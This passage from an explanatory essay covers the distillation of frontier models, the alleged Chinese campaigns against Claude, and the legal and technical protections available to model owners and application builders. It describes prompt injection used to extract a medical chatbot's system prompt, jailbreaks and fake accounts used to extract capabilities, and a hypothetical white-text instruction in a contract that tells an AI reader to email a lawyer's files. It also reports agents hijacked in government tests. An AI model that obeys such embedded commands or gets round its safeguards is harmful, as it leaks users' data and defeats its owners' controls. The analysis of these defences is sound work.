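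The students were also better than those of 2023. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so *s1* probably worked because Qwen had learned the mathematics in pre-training and the examples taught it to use that knowledge by working at length and checking its steps. Gudibande's conclusion about base models therefore still holds fairly well. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test that requires more factual knowledge, the same 1,000 examples raised the score only from 49.0% to 59.6%.

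More recent work suggests the gains can spread beyond the subjects the answers cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's own experiments, in which distillation greatly improved reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had allegedly collected. A distilled model also got better at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, even though the exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic gives no figures and has an interest in the conclusion. Its explanation is plausible, though, because reasoning skill helps with nearly every task, and Gudibande's student models had no reasoning traces to learn from.

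Timing may matter as well. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) recommends adding a frontier model's outputs early, around the end of pre-training, to give a student model a quick start in learning to reason. In this account, distillation mostly provides that start, and the student's developer still has to do a lot of training afterward.

An open-weight teacher allows a stronger method, on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher then gives its probabilities for every token of that answer, so the student is corrected where it goes wrong. In its technical report on Qwen3 (2025), Alibaba compared this with reinforcement learning on a student with 8 billion weights. Ordinary distillation had brought the student to 55.0% on AIME 2024. From that starting point, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in about 17,900 hours of chip time, while on-policy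 distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. A company that sells only text through an API prevents rivals from using this method on its model.

### The campaigns that Anthropic alleges

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of getting around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which they used for more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a letter to two US senators in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what was then the largest known campaign against it (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). In September, it accused seven Chinese companies, with much higher numbers.

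| Company | Exchanges alleged in February or June | Exchanges alleged in September | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | 151 million (May to July) | almost 25,000 in the June letter |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) | 5,380 in one network |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | no separate count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | no separate count |
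| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | 273 in one campaign |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | more than 1,500 |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count | no count |

Anthropic presents the exchange counts as minimums. Alibaba's two figures cover some of the same weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The September counts alone total about 190 million.

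Many of these exchanges involved work other than simple copying. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Such work helps a rival, but it is closer to using Claude as an assistant than to copying it, and the totals count both kinds of use together.

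Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed some customers' requests to Claude, presented its replies as coming from their own models, and saved exchanges for training. Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. Some contained surveillance footage, passwords and other companies' internal documents, which the senders had probably not agreed to share with an American company.

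These are a provider's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check that evidence because it is in Anthropic's private records. The company also has reasons to emphasize distillation, since it supports US limits on chip sales to China and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its claims have some support from others. In February OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. In September three US security agencies named six companies in a joint warning, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Five were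 also on Anthropic's list, and the sixth was StepFun.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had replied by the time TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters in June. The most direct answer came in July from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, after a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Xian pointed out that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked about training a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

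This is a good reply to the claim that K3 was largely a copy of Fable, although Fable had also been on sale for a few days in June before US restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw it. It is a weaker reply to Anthropic's own accusation, which concerns Claude Opus models that had been on sale for longer.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as normal across the industry and said that American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, has done this. It did its own pre-training for its Inkling model but used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, though, so Thinking Machines didn't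 need fake accounts to access it.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Chinese developers' own writing provides some of the best evidence of how they use American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These show that distillation goes well beyond university experiments. Companies have built software to automate it and hired people to prepare the training material. The government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but the documents contain no instruction to distill American models in particular.

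In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, for translation and ended up with 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. About 5,000 answers would cost little to buy, and the team could reuse them without going back to OpenAI. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this reuse appeals to companies short of chips, because they can use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

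Alibaba's researchers later used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A team from the university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide programming work. Most of these projects trained small models to do particular jobs, and their researchers published the details. The projects show that the practice is common in China, but they are much weaker evidence that a frontier model such as Kimi K3 depends on it.

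### What 16 million answers cost

Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure produced 2,000 tokens of output, at $15 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet models at the time.

16 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens

32 billion tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

At the same rate, MiniMax's share would cost $390,000 and DeepSeek's $4,500. Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 was about 20,000 times the combined cost for all three companies.

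The $480,000 covers only the teacher's output. Coding requests often include long files, and 20,000 input tokens per exchange at $3 per million would add $960,000 before discounts for repeated input. The later campaigns were bigger and aimed mainly at Opus models. At Anthropic's price of $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, the 190 million exchanges from September would cost about $7.6 million. The companies may have paid much less, because some of the networks that resell Claude in China rely on stolen payment cards. When Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, those customers also helped pay for Moonshot's training data.

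The estimate also leaves out the cost of the pre-trained model that distillation starts from. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the final run cost about $5.6 million. The 32 billion tokens of answers are 0.2% of that, so training on them once at DeepSeek's cost per token would add only about $12,000, far less than the price of the answers. But the final run was only part of what V3 cost, and Kimi K3 has about four times as many weights, which makes its pre-training much more expensive. After distillation, a developer that wants to compete at the frontier also has to pay for a lot of reinforcement learning.

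A company that already spends heavily on training can therefore add distillation at little cost, but distillation is a poor replacement for that spending. A company with no model of its own could distill into an open-weight model, as *s1* did, but its competitors could download the same starting model.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The US agencies' joint warning calls distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). An American official familiar with talks between the two governments told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason why Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms,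 data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security entrepreneur quoted by Just Security, says distillation is part of the reason for China's speed.

The evidence doesn't fully support the official's claim. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the American think tank SCSP charts both countries' best models on Epoch AI's index of general capability. China trailed by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and by roughly 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points, and a later comparison puts Kimi K3 about 5 behind Claude Fable 5. Most of the narrowing happened before the campaigns that Anthropic has counted. Distillation may still have contributed, because Microsoft researchers had already seen people with alleged links to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Without distillation, the gap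 might also have grown even more in 2025. SCSP, though worried about distillation, says that benchmark scores can't separate China's own progress from what it gained by copying.

Researchers have also looked for traces of distillation in the models. Lee, Zhou and colleagues, in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, propose checking whether a model gets its own identity wrong, for example by naming another company as its maker. Such a mistake can suggest copying, but it can't prove a deliberate campaign. Text from ChatGPT is all over the public internet, so a model could pick up the same habits from ordinary web pages.

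The effort that companies put into distillation suggests they expect to benefit from it. A campaign on Alibaba's scale takes thousands of accounts, staff to replace accounts that Anthropic closes, and several million dollars at list prices. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But a few million dollars is a small part of a frontier developer's budget, so the benefit they expect could be modest or large.

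Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, call for US sanctions on companies that copy models through their outputs, but concede that the effect of this copying is "unclear and disputed". They write that mixing another model's outputs into one's own training is difficult and doesn't always improve the result. One reader commented that this admission undercuts the rest of the article, which is only partly fair, because a practice with uncertain effects can still be worth stopping if stopping it takes little effort.

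Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to Claude and GPT would mostly hurt independent Chinese companies such as Moonshot, because large technology companies have valuable data of their own. It expects the setback to be temporary because China could quickly build an industry to supply data to the others. ByteDance, one of the country's biggest AI developers, is on neither Anthropic's list nor the agencies'. It may not have needed to distill from Claude, or it may have done so without being caught.

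Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers months of work on reasoning and coding, the skills Anthropic's customers pay most for, but it probably isn't the main reason they can build large models. To test this convincingly, a developer could train the same base model twice, once with a frontier model's answers and once without, and compare the two after all later training. Developers in China and the US could both run this test, but each side has a reason to publish only a result that suits it.

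### How model owners defend themselves

Copying a model costs little compared with the harm it might do. Anthropic's newest models brought in about $4.5 billion a month in the third quarter. If copying let a rival launch a month earlier and take 5% of one month's sales, Anthropic would lose over $200 million, hundreds of times the estimated $480,000 cost of copying. Defenses that only slow copying can therefore be worth a lot of money.

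Model owners look for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a single request from a copier can look innocent. One request for careful data analysis is normal, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of linked accounts are suspicious. Anthropic trains software to recognize such patterns, closes the accounts and shares what it learns with other developers and cloud companies. It also tries to trace accounts to the company behind them, because closing them one at a time achieves little. When it banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

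Owners can also make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, because full reasoning traces made distillation work much better after 2024. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly found ways to make Claude reproduce the hidden reasoning, and Anthropic has since changed its newest models to make that harder. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to see why a model made a mistake.

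To stop fake accounts, Wildeford and Bearman recommend checking the identity of customers who buy in large volumes, much as banks do. Anthropic now asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from a country that it doesn't serve. But some companies don't need accounts. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. Checking those people's identities wouldn't reveal where their conversations ended up.

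Strong defenses can drive a copier to other models, including a competitor's. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable's safeguards led Z.ai to give up trying to copy its hacking skills and switch to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. Anthropic also says it has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5, its most restricted model, which the public can't use. Restricting access this way is probably the most effective defense, but it gives up most of the sales that would pay for the model.

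None of this protects the leading developers from indirect copying. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so there is no need to query Claude or GPT. A company that Anthropic has shut out can download one of these models, run it on its own machines and train a student on its full output probabilities without sending Anthropic any requests.

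## What does the law protect?

A model's owner can close a copier's accounts, but the copier usually opens new ones, so owners have also turned to courts and governments. American law gives owners few rights over their models' answers, though American officials often call distillation theft. AI companies can use four kinds of legal protection.

| Protection | What the owner can stop | What rivals can still do |
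|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying of original text, pictures or code that a person created | Use the same idea or method in different words |
| Trade secret | Getting or using valuable secret information by improper means | Discover it independently, or by studying a product they obtained honestly |
| Patent | Use of a claimed invention, for about 20 years | Read the published patent and design something different |
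| Contract | Whatever the customer agreed not to do | Anything, if they never agreed to the contract |

### Who owns a prompt, and who owns the result?

Whether a rival may copy a prompt's text is a separate copyright question from whether the prompt's author owns what the model produces.

US copyright covers any text with a little creativity, but not short phrases or the ideas behind the words. A page-long system prompt with its own wording and examples may well qualify, while a line asking for a tiny 3D koala would not. Even if a prompt qualifies, a rival can legally put the same instructions in other words. A prompt written by an optimizer such as GEPA may have no copyright, because US law requires a human author. In China, a Shanghai district court ruled in 2025 that six sets of prompts for the image generator Midjourney didn't count as works because they merely listed subjects, styles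 and materials.

The US Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyrightability that, with current systems, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output to make that person its author. One of its examples was a detailed prompt for a photograph of a cat in a robe, reading the newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system chose the cat's coloring and pose, and added a human hand nobody had requested. The Office also thought that rewriting a prompt many times makes no difference, because the user is still choosing among results that the system produced. People own what they contribute themselves, such as a drawing that remains visible in the output, or their editing and arrangement of the results.

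Courts outside the United States have ruled both ways. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognized a man as the author of a picture because he had chosen a long series of prompts and adjusted the settings. The same year, a Prague court refused copyright to a DALL-E picture, finding that no person had created it. A designer who sells AI-generated posters may therefore be able to stop others from copying them in Beijing but not in the United States.

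### OpenEvidence against Pathway

A prompt that its owner keeps private might still qualify as a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because rivals don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions, argued that its system prompt met this test. It was valued at $1 billion when it sued a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical, in February 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown.

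In its complaint, OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks (messages that trick a model into ignoring its instructions) to build a "copycat" product. It claimed theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, breach of its terms of use and unfair competition. It also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works.

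Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case that June. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had called its prompt a "crown jewel" without telling the court, even in a sealed filing, what was in it. It also argued that OpenEvidence had alleged only attempts, whereas the law requires someone to have actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret. On the computer fraud claim, Pathway said that anyone could use the chatbot without logging in. On the contract claim, it said that unregistered visitors never clicked to accept the terms. On the use of credentials, it said that its chief medical officer was a Canadian doctor with no American identification number to enter, and it alleged that an OpenEvidence engineer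 had signed up to Pathway's product as a doctor.

Other plaintiffs could avoid some of these problems. A company can show its prompt to a judge under seal and make every user accept its terms. A harder question, raised by another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), is whether information that a chatbot gives out freely can still be a secret. According to a commentary on the legal site JD Supra, Pathway claims that questioning a public chatbot is lawful reverse engineering. The answer may depend largely on what the owner did to protect the information. Telling a model to keep its prompt secret is weak protection, as the *PRSA* tests showed.

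The case ended before the court decided any of this. OpenEvidence amended its complaint in August 2025, the month that Doximity, an American online network for doctors, announced it was buying Pathway. In October OpenEvidence withdrew the suit without prejudice, which left it free to sue again, and said it would pursue the same allegations in its existing suit against Doximity (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)). About a week later it settled a similar suit against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025)). The Doximity case ended in October 2026 (Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026)). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls the Pathway case perhaps the most closely watched of the Massachusetts trade-secret suits.

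Most prompt sellers couldn't use a favorable ruling, because a trade-secret suit can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, far more than a typical prompt is worth.

### Harness code

Copyright protects a program well against line-by-line copying. When Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, tens of thousands of copies soon existed, so it probably lost any claim that the code was still secret. It kept its copyright, though, and can still object to those copies.

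Copyright doesn't cover what a program does. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2012, in a dispute between SAS Institute and World Programming, that a program's functions and programming language have no copyright protection. It also ruled that a license can't stop a customer from observing how the program works to learn the ideas behind it. US copyright law similarly excludes methods and procedures.

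Programmers who want to rebuild a product without infringing its copyright use two teams. One studies the original and writes down what it does, and the other, which never sees the original code, writes a new program from that description. The rewrites that followed the Claude Code leak are lawful if they were made this way. Anyone who read Anthropic's code and then paraphrased it in Python is in a weaker legal position.

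Copyright protection for code that a model wrote is also uncertain. Claude Code's creator has said that Claude writes most of the program. If courts follow the Copyright Office's approach, Anthropic would hold copyright only in what its engineers contributed, and it might have to show a judge which parts those were.

Patents are a poor fit for harnesses. An applicant has to publish the invention and usually waits two years or more for a decision, by which time several new models have appeared. Since 2014, US courts have also rejected many software patents for covering abstract ideas.

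### Weights and the people who know how to make them

Trade-secret law fits weights much better. OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily to produce the weights of their best models, keep them private and would lose a great deal if a rival got them. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, because training software, not a person, sets the numbers. In China, unfair-competition law offers an alternative. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for ByteDance's video app Douyin against a company whose photo app contained a model with nearly the same structure and weights as Douyin's. The court treated the copying as unfair competition, not copyright infringement.

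A developer that publishes its weights gives up secrecy and can rely only on its license.

The knowledge behind the weights is harder to protect, because employees take it with them when they leave. xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees moved there at around the same time. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 and again in June, without leave to amend, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. She found that asking new employees about their past work isn't the same as encouraging them to steal secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that even if the suit had survived, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. That would be difficult, because a better training recipe slightly changes billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights where the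 recipe came from.

### Why distillation is mainly a contract matter

A company that distills a rival's model collects its answers without accessing its weights. In the Copyright Office's view, nobody owns the copyright in an answer that a model wrote alone. OpenAI's terms of use also transfer its "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output to the customer. Ordinary answers aren't secret either, since anyone can buy them. The reasoning that developers hide from customers has a better claim to be a secret, but Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets.

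Patent law might offer some protection against distillation. Google obtained a US patent on Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's distillation method in 2019, but it doesn't seem to have sued anyone over it, and a US patent wouldn't cover training that takes place in China.

The remaining protection is the contract with customers. OpenAI forbids customers to use its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Read literally, Anthropic's clause could cover many coding tools that run on Claude, so Anthropic has a lot of discretion over which customers to enforce it against.

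American court rulings on such terms have been mixed. In a 2022 appeal ruling that Pathway cited, LinkedIn failed to use the computer fraud law to stop the analytics company hiQ from collecting public profiles. But a judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. In 2024 another judge dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, which sells data from public websites, reasoning that X couldn't use state law to control the copying of posts that other people owned. A Chinese developer with thousands of fraudulent accounts looks more like hiQ's contractors than like Bright Data, and that helps Anthropic. Anthropic's clause would be harder to enforce against somebody who copied answers that users had posted in public.

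A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. The data vendors that allegedly supplied SenseTime may have broken a contract, but SenseTime itself may never have made one with Anthropic. Likewise, a company that trains on an open-weight model may have no contract with Anthropic, even if the model's developer distilled Claude.

EU law is broadly similar. Its trade secrets directive lets people learn secrets by testing a product on public sale, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A developer in Europe would therefore also depend on its own contract terms.

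### Enforcing the terms in China

If Anthropic sued Moonshot in California and won $50 million, it would still have to collect the money. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have accepted some American judgments, but they can refuse any that they consider contrary to China's sovereignty or public interest. An arbitration award would be easier to enforce, because both countries have joined the New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign awards with limited exceptions, including one for public policy. Anthropic could instead look for assets outside China, where Alibaba has many more than Moonshot.

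Anthropic would first have to show how much it had lost. MiniMax's 13 million alleged exchanges were worth roughly $390,000 at list prices. If MiniMax paid for them, the remaining loss is whatever business its improved model later took from Anthropic. Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions, acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

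Chinese law might provide a claim. Since October 2025, China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden businesses to use fraud or evade technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. Using fake accounts seems to fall under this ban, but Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and might struggle to prove any harm there. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have sued any of the accused companies in either country.

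### Companies that trained on other people's work

Defenders of the accused companies can point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their own models on huge quantities of text from the internet, often without permission and sometimes against a website's terms. Just Security quotes Musk, who called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" after it made its accusations in February 2026. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) describes questions about who owns the data in AI systems as "fraught".

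Just Security's article answers that the two practices differ. The Chinese developers allegedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past access controls. Authors and publishers can sue American developers in American courts, while an American developer has little chance of collecting damages from a Chinese one. The US government also has a security interest in keeping these capabilities out of China's military, regardless of what Anthropic did in the past.

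Anthropic's own history supports parts of both arguments. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that it could lawfully train on books it had bought, but that this did not excuse keeping a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. If a company may learn from a book without its author's permission, it is hard to see why learning from Claude's answers is wrong in itself. But how a company obtains the text matters, and fake accounts resemble pirated books in that respect. The security argument holds even if the developers behaved badly, but it is a reason for the government to act and doesn't give the developers a property right.

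### Governments step in

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) to extract capabilities from American models (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). The administration promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices, but it would only "explore" ways of holding foreign companies accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Chinese laboratories would be frightened.

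Congress has considered something stronger. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which members introduced on April 15 according to The Next Web, won the approval of the House Foreign Affairs Committee a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains how it would work:

1. Within 180 days, the government would identify the companies that extract capabilities from American models and the networks that supply fraudulent accounts.
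2. It would publish their names in a list of attackers.
3. Officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, whose members can't receive certain American goods, such as advanced chips, without a license.
4. The president could also freeze their property, but wouldn't have to.

The optional sanctions are deliberate. A president who can hold them back has something to bargain with.

The security agencies' joint warning in September also accused Chinese developers of buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share and of breaking the American companies' terms of use (Chan 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry said that the accusations lacked any legal basis and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext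 for suppressing Chinese companies (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The commerce ministry is partly right about the law, because no American statute specifically bans distillation, but it has little answer to the allegations of fraud.

By mid-October, the United States had added no company to the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A bipartisan bill that month would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance on resisting distillation (CyberScoop, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). On November 15, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the model theft bill (2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). Five days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended imposing costs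 on "illicit extraction" in a joint report.

The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. Z.ai later released GLM-5.3, and it is among the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude in 2026. The listing may have slowed Z.ai by making chips harder to get, but it didn't stop the alleged copying. Freezing a company's property would hurt it more, but could also hurt American companies. Cursor's Composer models, for example, start from Moonshot's Kimi, so a freeze on Moonshot would create a legal problem for SpaceX.

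An easier step would be to clarify what information American developers may share with one another. In April they were sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what competition law allowed. Just Security's article recommends a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like the 2014 statement that cleared the way for sharing information about cyberattacks.

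Weights that their owner keeps private have the strongest legal protection, largely because customers never receive them and a rival that has them would struggle to explain innocently how it got them. Harness code is well protected against copying, but the law does almost nothing to stop a rival from building its own version. A model's answers are protected by contract, which gives the owner some protection against American companies but very little against the Chinese companies it worries about most. Prompts have hardly any protection worth paying a lawyer to enforce.

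## What can a model's owner do for safety that its customers cannot?

The law gives a model's owner little control over an answer once a customer has it, but an owner that keeps its weights private has much more control over who can get answers, what the model will help with and whether a new model goes on sale. Many applications run on a few companies' models, so the owner can also change how people use AI across many products at once.

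### Controls at each end of the API

| Control | Owner that keeps the weights | Application builder that rents the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Can train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Can write instructions, and sometimes fine-tune the model on the owner's terms |
| Filtering | Can screen requests and answers from all its customers | Can screen traffic in its own product |
| Monitoring | Can look for patterns across all accounts | Sees only its own users |
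| Identity checks | Can require them of any customer | Can require them of its own users |
| Closing accounts | Ends a customer's access to the model | Ends a user's access to one application |
| Release | Can withhold a model or offer it first to selected customers | Can decline to use it |
| Withdrawal | Can take a model away from everybody | Can remove it from its own product |

Training changes the weights, so a model's trained refusals remain in place wherever the weights are run. Filters are separate programs on the owner's servers that scan the traffic and block some of it, so anyone who runs the weights elsewhere does so without those filters.

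Identity checks let an owner offer different customers different versions of the same service. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the filters on hacking-related work for customers who verify their identity. The lowest of its three tiers covers defensive work such as analyzing malware, and individuals can join with a government photo ID. The middle tier is for organizations that attack systems with permission to find their weaknesses, and it allows up to 75 users. The top tier, for testing things like power grids and flight systems, allows 25, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

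An owner can withdraw a model within days, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Moonshot can stop serving Kimi K3, but it can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

### What closing accounts achieves

Anthropic (2025) reported closing 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024. The company reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites 1.45 million for the second half. In that period, 52,000 users appealed and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals. The low rate could mean that most bans were right or that appeals are hard to win.

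These totals are a poor measure of prevented harm because they include people who used Claude from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. A smaller set of cases is more informative. AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it closed between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to write malware and 54 to move around inside compromised networks.

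When a company bans a user, the user loses access only to that company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, along with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia, using both typed ChatGPT requests and an automated chatbot. OpenAI banned the network, which presumably slowed it down, but the network could have moved to an open-weight model that nobody can ban it from using.

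Bans also affect innocent people. A whole company can lose access to Claude, and if that company sells an application, its customers lose the application too.

### What a builder can do

Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a contract, in white text, for any AI that reads it to email the lawyer's files to an outside address. The maker of the contract-review application can instruct the model to ignore commands inside contracts, and it can run a filter that looks for them. It can also leave out the email tool, or require the lawyer to approve anything that leaves the firm.

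The last two are the most dependable, because they limit the damage even if the trick works. The instruction is the weakest, because it reaches the model as text, just as the contract does, and the model may follow the contract instead. Many of the custom GPTs in the *PRSA* tests revealed their prompts despite instructions not to.

A model's tendency to obey commands it finds in documents comes from its weights, which a company building an application on the model can't change. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents built on several models. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. A company that chose DeepSeek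 to save money would have started with that weakness, however carefully it wrote its prompts.

Choosing a model that is harder to hijack is therefore one of the builder's most important safety decisions, and price or nationality is a poor guide. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. When CAISI used software to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

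A builder that hosts an open-weight model can retrain it, so the builder takes on a model owner's responsibilities with few of the resources. A builder that rents a model also has to accept limits on its product. For example, Anthropic requires members of its verification program to get separate approval before they use the relaxed filters to serve customers. It accepts products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but it doesn't yet accept ones in which customers write their own prompts.

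### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to sell it to the public. The reason was the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

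Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

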